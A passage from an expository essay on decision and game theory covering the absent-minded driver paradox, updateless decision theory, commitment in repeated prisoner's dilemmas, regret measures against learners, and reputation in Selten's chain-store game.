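f₃ and f₄ are still tied, but this does no harm if both copies break the tie the same way, as two runs of one program will. Two separately written programs might break it differently, and if copy 1 followed f₃ and copy 2 followed f₄, both would return A. Dai's repair therefore relies on the copies having the same code and preferences. He doubted that logical links alone could lead agents with different aims to a fair outcome.

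The repair also requires a lot of computation. With n possible inputs and m possible outputs, there are mⁿ maps. With two outputs, two inputs give four maps, ten give 1,024, and a hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰, whereas UDT1 compares only the two outputs each time. McAllister points out that the agent needs to search only once, since EU(f) doesn't depend on the input, and can look up its answer afterwards. That doesn't shorten the first search, so UDT1.1 defines the right answer but provides no practical way to compute it for all but tiny problems.

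The policy earns its $10 here purely through coordination among one agent's own decision points. Unlike the policy of paying in counterfactual mugging, it does not rely on a predictor that rewards the agent for its disposition. No rival backs down, and neither copy has to do anything it would regret. If copy 1 expects copy 2 to take B, it gets $10 by taking A and nothing by switching. A case-by-case agent would do just as well if it had a minute to plan before Omega copied it, because, unlike in the mugging, it would not later want to abandon the plan.

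### The absent-minded driver

A forgetful person can have a similar problem with himself. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagined a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home on the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (a payoff of 0), the second leads home (4), and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel (1). The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

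He therefore can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so his expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Randomising helps only because he may face two choices in one trip that he can't tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, without this kind of forgetting, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one.

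The trouble starts when he reaches an exit. A driver who continues two-thirds of the time sees the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, then, 3/5 of the exits he sees are first exits, and it seems reasonable for him to believe with probability 3/5 that he is at the first one now. Suppose he reconsiders p with this belief. If he is at the first exit, his prospects are 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, they are p + 4(1 − p). The weighted average is

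3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

which is highest at p = 1/3. By this reckoning, he would raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8 by exiting twice as often as he had planned. Yet he has learned nothing he didn't expect, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences are the same.

He can't solve the problem by repeating the calculation until his belief and his choice are consistent. They are consistent when he exits with probability 5/9, but a driver who does that averages only about 1.19 per trip, less than he would get by sticking to his plan.

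### The calculation at the exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no paradox or inconsistency. They argued that the driver at an exit decides only what to do at that exit, although he knows he will reason the same way at the other. So he should hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed at the planned 2/3 and compare the two acts open to him now.

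If he exits, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second:

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

If he continues from the first exit, he will reach the second, where he continues with probability 2/3 for 1 and exits with probability 1/3 for 4, an average of 2. If he continues from the second exit, he gets 1:

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The calculation that favoured 1/3 applied a new p to both exits but kept the belief of 3/5, which is correct only for someone who continues with probability 2/3. If he changed what he does at both exits, that belief would have to change too.

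The obvious repair is to let the belief vary with p. A driver who always continues with probability p is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + p), so his expected payoff at an exit is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This is highest at about p = 0.53, which is still not 2/3. Commenters on a forum post by Dai (2009), also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, worked this out and identified the fault. When a trip continues past the first exit, the formula counts its payoff twice, once at each exit, although the driver receives it only once.

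Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, nevertheless defend 0.53. They agree that 2/3 is the best plan in advance, but argue that at an exit the driver learns that he isn't already on the road to the disastrous area. Their main support is a betting argument. Suppose someone offers the driver one bet before he leaves and another at every exit he reaches. In their model, unless he updates as they recommend, there is a pair of bets he will accept that loses him money wherever he ends up.

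This is a good argument for his beliefs at the exit, but a weaker one for continuing with probability 0.53. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, illustrates the difference with a car that continues with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. At each one, a forgetful passenger can buy a $30 lottery ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. A single ticket bought at the start would win a quarter of the time, for an average loss of $5. But a passenger who buys at every intersection she reaches gains $5 on average, because she holds one losing ticket on half the trips, two losing tickets on a quarter, and two winning tickets on the remaining quarter. She is right to weight trips by the number of intersections she sees, because she buys a ticket at each. The driver, however, gets only one payoff per trip, and if he continues with probability 0.53, he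 averages about 1.28, compared with 1.33 under the plan.

Not everyone accepts, either, that the driver should treat the other exit as fixed. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein asked what "mysterious psychic process" would make him think that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. This resembles the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. Milano and Perea describe a 2015 analysis by Schwarz in which a causal agent holds the other exit fixed and arrives at 2/3. An evidential agent treats its choice as a sign of what it does at both exits and, under one way of forming beliefs, arrives at 0.53. So a causal agent, which refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, can carry out the updateless policy here without precommitment.

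The updateless agent avoids the dispute because it never asks which exit it has reached. It chooses a single p for both exits and counts each trip once, from the start. In Dai's post, the program receives a random string as input at each exit and exits on a third of all possible strings. This already requires choosing a whole map from strings to actions, since "exit on a third of the strings" doesn't specify what to do with any particular string. Dai concedes that it is awkward for the solution to give the right answer without using the probability of being at the first exit, a quantity that intuitively ought to matter.

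A variant by the economist Itzhak Gilboa connects the driver to Dai's two copies. Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents who share his payoffs and take the exits in random order, neither knowing who comes first. In one equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. They get home, for a payoff of 4, if the agent who continues comes first, and get 0 otherwise. The average is 2, which Piccione and Rubinstein note is unattainable in the original problem, where nothing distinguishes the driver's two selves. Numbers like those Dai's copies have would be valuable to him even if they carried no information about the road, because a policy can assign different acts to different numbers.

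### An absent-minded bargainer

The agreement between planning and acting also holds in a game with an opponent. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2026) studies a proposer who repeatedly offers one of two deals to a respondent, who accepts or rejects. Each side prefers a different deal, and if they haven't agreed by a deadline, both get 0. A respondent who can count the rounds will accept anything in the last one, so by backward induction the proposer gets her preferred deal at once. But Wittbrodt's respondent can't tell one round from another.

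Wittbrodt compares two ways for an agent to choose. The agent can fix in advance one probability of accepting the worse deal, or decide again each time it receives that offer, taking its later behaviour as given. Both methods lead to the same equilibria.

Suppose there are two rounds, nobody discounts, and each side values its preferred deal at 2 and the other at 1. In one equilibrium, the proposer offers her preferred deal in the first round and tosses a fair coin between the deals in the second, while the respondent accepts the worse deal half the time. When he receives the worse offer, he is in the first round with probability 0.8. Accepting gives him 1. Rejecting gives him an expected 1.25 if he is in the first round and nothing if he is in the second, so its expected value is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. He is therefore indifferent, as the driver was, and one-half is also the acceptance probability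 he would have chosen in advance.

He averages 1.125 in this equilibrium, more than the 1 he would get if he could count. The extra 0.125 depends on an opponent, because the proposer sometimes concedes for fear that he will reject her last offer. Wittbrodt compares him to a bargaining committee whose mandate lists acceptable proposals without regard to the date. The committee may know that the deadline is tomorrow, but its mandate still makes a last-minute ultimatum less effective. Such rigidity doesn't guarantee a gain, since immediate agreement on the proposer's favourite is also an equilibrium, and in the example with the coin the talks fail one time in eight.

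### Good acts in a poor policy

In the driver's problem, a best policy is also locally optimal: no single change of act improves on it while the agent's other acts stay fixed. But a locally optimal policy may not be the best, as in the earlier coin-flip game, where asking for $10 on heads and asking for $10 on tails each made sense given the other, although asking for $20 both times paid more. Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar case of a man who makes two choices and forgets the first before he makes the second. He can be stuck with an inferior pair because neither choice is worth changing by itself. UDT1.1 avoids this by comparing the pairs directly.

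The first half of the relationship holds only if the driver can randomise. If he can't, his best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1. But if he follows that plan, then at an exit he would give each location probability 1/2, and exiting would be worth 2. Always exiting isn't locally optimal either, because a driver who always exits must be at the first exit, and he would get home by continuing just this once. So no policy passes the local test, even though always continuing is the better plan. Piccione and Rubinstein thought this version showed the paradox at full strength, and saw no reason why a rational person must be able to randomise.

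The best plan can also stop being locally optimal when memory fails unevenly, as when a driver recognises the first exit but can't tell at the second which one he has reached. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* relaxes the usual assumption that each situation belongs to exactly one group of situations the driver can't tell apart. It constructs such a case and shows that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

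## The repeated prisoner's dilemma with one committed player

Wittbrodt's forgetful bargainer gained an eighth of a point because he couldn't count the rounds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who can count them gains far more if he commits to a whole strategy and the other player knows what it is. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0.

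### Play without commitment

If both players know that the game lasts exactly three rounds, backward induction implies that they defect in round 3, therefore in round 2, and therefore in round 1, so each gets 1 per round. The same argument applies to a game of three hundred rounds.

Both players defect in every round of any Nash equilibrium, not just the subgame perfect one. If an equilibrium included some cooperation, there would be a last round in which someone cooperated. That player could defect in that round instead and gain at least 1. She would lose nothing later, because both players were going to defect from then on anyway and she can always get at least 1 a round by defecting. So without commitment each player gets 3 from three rounds.

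Backward induction has nowhere to start if nobody knows which round will be the last. *Repeated Games*, an online textbook chapter, gives the example of two construction firms that bid for city contracts. Bidding high counts as cooperating and undercutting as defecting. After each contract, the city offers another with probability δ, which plays the role of the discount factor. Suppose one firm follows the strategy known as grim trigger: it cooperates until the other firm defects, and then defects forever. The other firm can cooperate throughout, for a total of 3/(1 − δ), or defect at once, for 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

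3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 1/2. With δ at 1/4, the defector averages 4 a round and cooperation breaks down. With δ at 3/4, she averages only 2, compared with 3 for cooperating.

The folk theorem extends this reasoning to other patterns of play. In the chapter's version, the players follow an agreed pattern that gives each of them more than the one-round equilibrium does, and if either departs from it, both return to that equilibrium for good. Let v be a player's agreed payoff in each round, d the most she can get by departing from the pattern once, and e her payoff in the one-round equilibrium. The punishment deters her if

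δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − e)

For steady cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2 again.

The agreed pattern can be very unequal. Suppose one player defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones, while the other always cooperates. If both are very patient, the first player averages about 4 per round and the second about 1.5. If the players punish any deviation with permanent defection, this pattern is an equilibrium when δ is at least about 0.84. The same pattern with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium. A commitment can therefore determine which equilibrium the players reach when the game has no known end, and it can produce outcomes that are impossible in any equilibrium when the length is fixed.

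### Three rounds and one promise

Now suppose one player, the leader, commits to a strategy for all three rounds, and the follower learns it before they start. He will defect in rounds 1 and 2. In round 3, he will cooperate if she cooperated in both earlier rounds and defect otherwise. Her best response produces the following play.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's act | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | |
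| Follower's act | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | |
| Leader's payoff | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Follower's payoff | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the follower defects in round 1, the leader defects throughout, and she gets at most 1 a round, or 3 in total. If she waits until round 2 to defect, she gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. If she cooperates in all three rounds, she gets 0 + 0 + 3 = 3. She does best by cooperating in the first two rounds and defecting in the third, which gives her 0 + 0 + 5 = 5. The leader then gets 10, compared with 3 without commitment, so the value of commitment is 7. He would get only 9 if both players cooperated in every round.

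The leader needs to bind himself to his promise to cooperate in round 3, but not to his threat to punish the follower, since he would want to defect after an early defection by her anyway. By round 3 he has had his two payoffs of 5 and the follower is about to defect, so he would get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A leader who decided case by case would defect. The follower would foresee this and defect from the start, and both would end up with 3. The leader is in the same position as Gauthier's early farmer, who has already had his neighbour's help and has nothing more to gain by returning it.

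The leader can do slightly better, because a reward of 5 is more than the follower needs. Suppose he commits to cooperating in round 3 only with probability p. She then expects 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p from that round, and she will go along if this is more than the 3 she could get by defecting throughout, which requires p to be above 1/2. His own expected total is 10 + (1 − p), which rises towards 10.5 as p falls towards 1/2. At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, so he gets the full 10.5 only if she breaks the tie in his favour.

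He also gives up the least by rewarding her in round 3. If he cooperates there while she defects, he gives up 1 and she gains 4. If he cooperated in round 2 instead, he would give up 2 and she would gain only 3.

### Longer games

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, study this kind of commitment in general. Stackelberg strategies are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who observed the advantage of committing first in a model of two competing firms. In the paper, the leader commits to an algorithm whose moves can depend on earlier rounds, the time remaining and its own coin tosses. The follower knows the leader's algorithm and chooses the best algorithm to play against it.

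The leader could repeat his best one-round commitment. In the prisoner's dilemma this earns him 1 a round, since the follower defects whatever he commits to do in a single round. The paper's Lemma 2 shows that he can do better in games of three or more rounds, and that the advantage per round doesn't vanish as games get longer. The proof gives two strategies, using the same payoffs as above. In a game of T rounds, a leader who commits to grim trigger earns 3(T − 1). If he instead defects for the first half and cooperates for the second, again punishing any defection by the follower, he earns 4T − 3. In both cases, the follower's best response is to cooperate until the last round and then defect.

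The table applies these formulas to ten rounds and adds a more demanding strategy in the last row.

| Leader's commitment | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in every round | 10 | 10 |
| Cooperate unless the follower defects | 27 | 32 |
| Defect for five rounds, then cooperate for five | 37 | 17 |
| Defect for seven rounds, then cooperate for three | 41 | 11 |

The follower gains most when the leader commits to grim trigger, and she then scores more than he does. In the last row, she scores only 1 more than if nobody had committed. If the leader committed to defecting for eight rounds, she would get 8 by complying with his commitment and 10 by defecting throughout, so she would defect and he would get only 10.

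In the prisoner's dilemma, the follower always has this protection, because no leader can push her below 1 a round. Collina and colleagues note that in some other games, a follower facing an optimal leader in the repeated game can average far less than she would in a single round.

To find a nearly optimal strategy for any two-player game, they first work out the lowest payoff to which the leader can hold the follower. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, and he does it by defecting. They then ask how often each combination of acts should occur. Let a be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, b the share in which only the leader defects, c the share in which only the follower defects, and d the share in which both defect. The leader wants to maximise

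3a + 5b + d

subject to

3a + 5c + d ≥ 1 and a + b + c + d = 1

The first condition is that the follower must average at least what she would get under punishment. The problem is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The solution is a = 1/3 and b = 2/3, which gives the leader 13/3 (about 4.33) a round and the follower exactly 1. No commitment can give the leader an average of more than 13/3 a round, whatever the length of the game.

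The last step turns these shares into a schedule, with the follower's worst rounds first and her best rounds last. If her best rounds came first, she would collect those payoffs and then defect. In an eleven-round game, the leader defects while the follower cooperates for six rounds, both cooperate for the next three, and the leader cooperates while the follower defects for the last two. If the follower ever departs from this schedule, the leader defects in every remaining round. The leader gets 39 and the follower gets 19, compared with 11 each without commitment.

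This general recipe isn't the best one for a game this short. A leader who defects for seven of the eleven rounds and then cooperates gets 44. But the recipe's shortfall from 13/3 a round shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so it matters little in a long game.

The follower must also be able to work out her best response. Collina and colleagues prove that this can be computationally intractable against an arbitrary leader algorithm, even one that runs quickly. Their schedules avoid the problem because the follower only needs to see that keeping to the schedule gives her a higher payoff than the punishment.

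### When leading helps

Committing first need not hurt the leader in other two-player games either, provided he can commit to probabilities and not just to a definite act. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that his payoffs are then at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves. They are also at least as high as in any correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an act to each player and neither can gain by disobeying.

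For Nash equilibria, the reason is that the leader can commit to his own part of the equilibrium, and the follower's part is already a best response to it. She may have another best response that he likes less, but he can usually break the tie by shifting his probabilities slightly, giving up as little of his payoff as he likes. In some games he can't, and his possible payoffs as leader then form a range, of which only the top is sure to match his payoff in his best Nash equilibrium.

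A one-round game from Collina and colleagues' paper shows what randomising can add. The leader chooses the row, and his payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1/4, 1 | 3/4, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1 |

The leader gets 1/4 more from Top than from Bottom whatever the follower does, so if they choose simultaneously, he plays Top, she plays Left, and he gets 1/4. If he commits to Bottom, she plays Right and he gets 1/2. If he commits to playing Bottom just over half the time, she still prefers Right, and his average comes close to (3/4 + 1/2)/2 = 5/8. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, prove that unless a game has ties of a certain kind, a leader whose best commitment beats every Nash equilibrium has to randomise.

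Commitment gives no advantage in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium both randomise equally and average 0. A leader who commits to equal probabilities also averages 0, whatever the other player does. But if the matching player commits to showing heads, the other shows tails, and the leader loses 1 every time. Collina and colleagues show that repeating a zero-sum game doesn't raise the value of leading either.

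Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem assumes that the follower knows the leader's probabilities but not which act the leader will take. If the follower could also foresee the result of the leader's coin toss, the leader would lose at matching pennies just as if he had committed to heads.

These results mostly concern two-player games. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* also covers games with three or more players, where most of its two-player conclusions no longer hold.

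### Two kinds of regret

Real opponents rarely announce their strategies, so a player may have to learn from experience which acts give high payoffs. Computer scientists usually judge such learners by their regret. Ordinary regret is the difference between the learner's total payoff and the total she would have received by repeating her best single act, with the opponent's moves held fixed. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round falls towards zero as the game gets longer.

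Holding the opponent's moves fixed makes sense if the opponent is the weather. It makes much less sense if the opponent reacts. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the comparison then describes a strange situation in which the opponent responds to what the learner really did, while she secretly does something else. They proposed policy regret as a replacement, in which the opponent reacts to the alternative too. Let u(x₁, …, xₜ) be the learner's payoff in round t, which can depend on everything she has done so far. For payoffs instead of the losses they use, the two measures are

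ordinary regret = max over y of Σ [u(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − u(x₁, …, xₜ)]

policy regret = max over y of Σ [u(y, …, y) − u(x₁, …, xₜ)]

where y is a single act repeated in every round.

Against grim trigger, the two measures give opposite verdicts. Here are two ways of playing a hundred rounds.

| Learner's play | Payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
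| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |

The cooperator has an ordinary regret of 200 because she faced a hundred cooperative moves and could have earned 5 from each by defecting if those moves had stayed the same. The defector has no ordinary regret because after round 1 she faced only defection, and defecting was the right reply to it. The defector's policy regret is 196 because she provoked that defection.

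Policy regret compares whole policies, much as an updateless agent does, but in hindsight and without a prior. Here, the comparison includes only policies that repeat the same action every round.

Arora and colleagues prove that for any learning method, some opponent with unlimited memory will cause high policy regret. Their proof uses an opponent who picks one act that the learner might try first and punishes her in every later round if she starts with it. She can't discover this rule without risking the punishment. Grim trigger creates a similar difficulty, since one experimental defection ruins the rest of the game.

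If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the learner can do much better by repeating each act for a block of rounds. For example, suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous act. A learner who repeats each act for ten rounds gets 27 or 30 from a block of cooperation, depending on what she did just before it, and only 10 or 14 from a block of defection, so she learns to cooperate by comparing blocks.

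Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that the two kinds of regret can conflict even when the opponent's memory is short. In their example, a player whose last two actions match gets 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. After switching, she gets 0 until her last two actions match again. She does best by never switching, although in each round, taken alone, switching would have given her twice as much.

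They also found that the conflict disappears when both players use no-regret methods that change their behaviour only gradually. Each player's recent moves then have little effect on what the other does next, so treating the other's moves as fixed is nearly accurate. This is only limited reassurance, because two such learners will settle into mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. They will have almost no regret of either kind, since this version of policy regret counts only reactions to recent moves.

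### Leading a learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a player who knows his opponent is a no-regret learner can get arbitrarily close to the payoff of his best one-round commitment. The result requires that none of her actions be weakly dominated, meaning that some alternative is always at least as good. He plays the commitment in every round, adjusted slightly to break ties, and she has to learn the best response to avoid regret. In the game with Top and Bottom, he can earn nearly 5/8 a round by playing Bottom just over half the time, without announcing anything.

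In doing so, the leader builds up ordinary regret of his own, because each time he plays Bottom he gets 1/4 less than he would have gotten by playing Top against the same move by the follower. Collina and colleagues use this game to prove that a leader sometimes cannot come close to his best payoff while keeping his own regret low.

The result of Deng and colleagues doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is dominated. In each round where the learner cooperates, she would have earned at least 1 more by defecting against the same move by the leader. Each act of cooperation therefore adds at least 1 to her regret, so a no-regret learner must end up defecting almost all the time. The leader can then average at most about 1 a round. His promises and threats have no effect on her because her regret is calculated without counting how he would have reacted. The strategies that earn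 him up to 13/3 a round work only on a follower who compares ways of playing the whole repeated game.

In other games, a learner can be easier to exploit than a fully informed follower. Deng and colleagues consider learners who favour the action with the highest total payoff so far, as several popular methods do. Their example is this game, with a small payoff set here to 0.05. The leader again chooses the row.

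| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.05 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The best one-round commitment earns the leader 0. If he plays Bottom more than half the time, the follower chooses Middle and he gets −2. If he plays Bottom half the time or less, he averages at most 0 whatever she plays.

Suppose he plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. Over the first half, Left would have earned the learner a total of 25, Right 0 and Middle −500. She has been playing Left, and he has earned about 0. Once he switches to Bottom, Left's total falls below Right's within about 25 rounds. Middle is now her best reply, but its total starts at −500 and rises by only 1 a round, so it doesn't catch up with Right until the end. She therefore plays Right for about 475 rounds, and he gets 2 each time, or about 950 in all.

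By the ordinary measure the learner has no regret, because no single act would have earned her more than her total of about 0. Yet she would have gained about 475 if she had played Middle every time she played Right. Swap regret measures how much she could have gained by replacing one act with another wherever she used it. Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner with no swap regret, nobody can average more than he would get from his best one-round commitment. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner if she has only two acts or the game is zero-sum.

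With more than one learner, even the lower guarantee can fail. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game in which a player facing two no-regret learners gets strictly less than he would get from commitment if both opponents knew his strategy and played a Nash equilibrium in response.

A player doesn't need to be updateless to lead a learner in this way. The learner responds to acts that have already happened, so a case-by-case player who looks far enough ahead also sees that playing Top now will lead to better results later. In the three-round game, by contrast, the follower's early cooperation depends on an act that the leader hasn't yet taken and won't want to take when the time comes.

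### When an updateless player is a leader

An updateless player leads in this sense only if the opponent learns or predicts the policy and responds to it. Let σ(π) be the strategy that the opponent uses when the updateless player's policy is π. If the opponent's strategy is certain given the policy, the updateless player chooses π to maximise

U(π, σ(π))

If σ(π) is a best response to π for every policy π, this is exactly the leader's problem. In the three-round game, the updateless player then chooses the policy that earns 10, or nearly 10.5 with a coin toss, and carries it out in round 3 without a contract.

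If σ(π) is the same strategy for every π, the updateless player can't influence which strategy its opponent uses, so its best policy is an ordinary best response to that strategy. It always defects against an opponent who always defects. If the opponent will play grim trigger for ten rounds regardless of π, it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, as does a case-by-case player who knows the opponent's strategy. Grim trigger reacts to the other player's past moves, but the opponent's choice to use it here doesn't depend on the other player's policy.

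Most opponents will fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose an updateless player in the three-round game can't tell which of two kinds of follower it faces. With prior probability s, she predicts its policy correctly and cooperates in rounds 1 and 2 only if she foresees the reward. Otherwise she is a trusting follower who cooperates in rounds 1 and 2 and defects in round 3 regardless. Keeping the promise earns 10 against either kind. Breaking it earns 3 against the follower who predicts the policy and 11 against the trusting one, so its expected payoff is 11 − 8s. The updateless player therefore keeps the promise if s is above 1/8.

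The committed player has to rely on that prior even in round 3, when it has seen the follower cooperate twice and could gain 1 by defecting. A case-by-case player defects there, whichever kind of follower it thinks it faces. A follower who can predict this will defect from the start.

As with the randomised reward, she cooperates if she thinks the leader's chance of cooperating in round 3 is above 1/2, so her prediction doesn't have to be perfect. But she needs some reason for her belief, because being updateless makes a player keep its policy without making that policy known. In some games, a record of earlier conduct can provide that reason.

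The calculation also assumes that the follower plays her best response to the leader's policy. She might instead make her own commitment first, or make her cooperation conditional on his policy. If she could commit, before learning his policy, to defect against anyone who planned to defect in rounds 1 and 2, a leader who knew this would no longer gain from that plan.

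## The chain store: reputation in place of commitment

A record of earlier conduct is most useful to a player who meets many opponents in turn, each of whom can see how he treated the others. The standard example is a game Reinhard Selten published in 1978. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) describes the game as one in which a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one rival may open a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, and each knows everything that has happened so far. If a rival enters, the owner of the chain (the incumbent) can accommodate her by sharing the market, or fight her with a price war.

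| | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She stays out | 1 | 5 |
| She enters and he accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| She enters and he fights | 0 | 0 |

The incumbent's total is the sum of his payoffs in the 20 towns.

### Working back from the last town

In town 20, the incumbent has no later rivals to deter. If the last rival enters, he gets 2 by accommodating her and 0 by fighting, so he accommodates. She foresees this and enters, whatever he did in the first 19 towns. Fighting in town 19 therefore can't keep her out, so he accommodates there too, and the rival in town 19 enters. The same reasoning applies back to town 1. Every rival enters, he accommodates them all, and he ends with 40.

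If he could bind himself to fight every entrant, and the rivals knew it, each would get 0 by entering and 1 by staying out. They would all stay out and he would get 100, so the value of commitment is 60. Keeping this commitment also takes less sacrifice than in the three-round prisoner's dilemma, where the leader had to give up a point in the last round, because here he never has to fight anyone.

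It is a Nash equilibrium for the incumbent to fight every entrant and for potential entrants to stay out. But like Alice's threat of revenge, this equilibrium isn't subgame perfect, because the incumbent would not want to fight if someone did enter.

Selten found the argument for accommodation hard to believe as a prediction. The incumbent could fight the first eleven entrants, get nothing from them, and still finish with 45 if this frightened off the other nine, but the argument implies that nothing he does can frighten them. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that each new entrant would still expect accommodation even after watching him fight all her predecessors. They trace this to an assumption of common knowledge, which means that everyone knows accommodating is his best reply to entry, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so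 on. Entrants who are certain of this can't learn anything from his conduct.

One way out is to let the series of towns go on forever. Fighting an entrant costs the incumbent 2 now. If it keeps out all later entrants, he gains 3 in each later town, which is worth the cost if

2 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ)

or if δ is at least 0.4. The threat is then credible, but accommodating everyone is still an equilibrium too, so the players could end up with either.

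Rosenthal kept the 20 towns but changed how the players reason. He thought each player should treat the others' later moves as uncertain, and should expect mistakes to be more likely when they reduce a player's payoff only slightly. Small doubts about the last town would then slightly reduce the incumbent's loss from fighting in the town before, and this effect would grow with each earlier town. He only sketched this argument for the chain store. Two papers published the following year gave a full solution by making the rivals unsure what kind of player the incumbent was.

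### A one-in-ten chance of a fighter

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, suppose that rivals initially assign a small probability p to the incumbent gaining from fighting, perhaps because he has low costs or enjoys being tough. Such an incumbent always fights, while an ordinary one has the payoffs in the table and decides case by case. Milgrom and Roberts instead assume that fighting is always costly, but that the incumbent has a small chance of following a fixed rule such as "always fight". In both models, an ordinary incumbent fights early entrants to be mistaken for a committed one.

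Kreps and Wilson's solution applies directly to Selten's payoffs. A rival gains 1 by entering if the incumbent accommodates her and loses 1 if he fights, so she enters only if she thinks the chance of a fight is no more than 1/2. If n rivals, including her, have yet to decide, then in equilibrium she stays out if p is above (1/2)ⁿ and enters if it is below.

Suppose p is 1/10. This is more than 1/16, the threshold when four rivals are left, but less than 1/8, the threshold when three are left. The first 17 rivals therefore stay out. If one did enter, the ordinary incumbent would fight with certainty in the first 16 towns and with probability 7/9 in the 17th. Since none of them enters, the rivals learn nothing about him, and p stays at 1/10.

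Deterrence fails in town 18, where a committed incumbent would still fight but an ordinary one fights with probability only 1/3. The chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, so the rival expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from entering, and she enters.

If the incumbent accommodates the rival in town 18, everyone knows that he is ordinary. The last two rivals enter as well, and he gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 from the last three towns. If he fights, the probability that he is committed rises to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. The rival in town 19 is now indifferent, and in equilibrium she stays out with probability 2/3. If she stays out, he gets 5 in her town and 2 in the last town, where the rival enters. If she enters, he can expect 4 from the last two towns. Fighting in town 18 therefore earns him 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 4 = 6 on average, the same as accommodating.

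He has to randomise for this to work. If ordinary incumbents always fought in town 18, a fight there would give the next rival no new information, and she would enter anyway. If they never fought, a single fight would convince everyone that he was committed, so an ordinary incumbent would gain by fighting too.

An ordinary incumbent thus averages 17 × 5 + 6 = 91. The same calculation for other starting beliefs gives the following totals.

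| What the rivals believe at the start | Average total for an ordinary incumbent |
|---|---|
| He is certainly ordinary | 40 |
| 1 chance in 1,000 that he is committed | 73 |
| 1 chance in 10 that he is committed | 91 |

A binding and well-known policy would earn him 100 points, so with a prior of 1/10 his reputation gives him 51 of the 60 points he would gain from commitment. Each time p halves, one more town at the end becomes exposed to entry, and he loses an average of 3 points in each exposed town. The number of exposed towns doesn't depend on how many come before them. If there were a thousand towns and p were 1/1,000, he would still lose only the last nine. But if p were exactly zero, he would lose all thousand.

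Kreps and Wilson prove that this is essentially the only reasonable outcome, provided that seeing the incumbent fight never makes the rivals think he is less likely to be committed. They also report Milgrom's suggestion that even less doubt is enough. If every rival knows that the incumbent is ordinary but is unsure whether the others know it, each still has a reason to stay out, because the incumbent may fight to keep up his reputation with the others.

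### Counting the surprises

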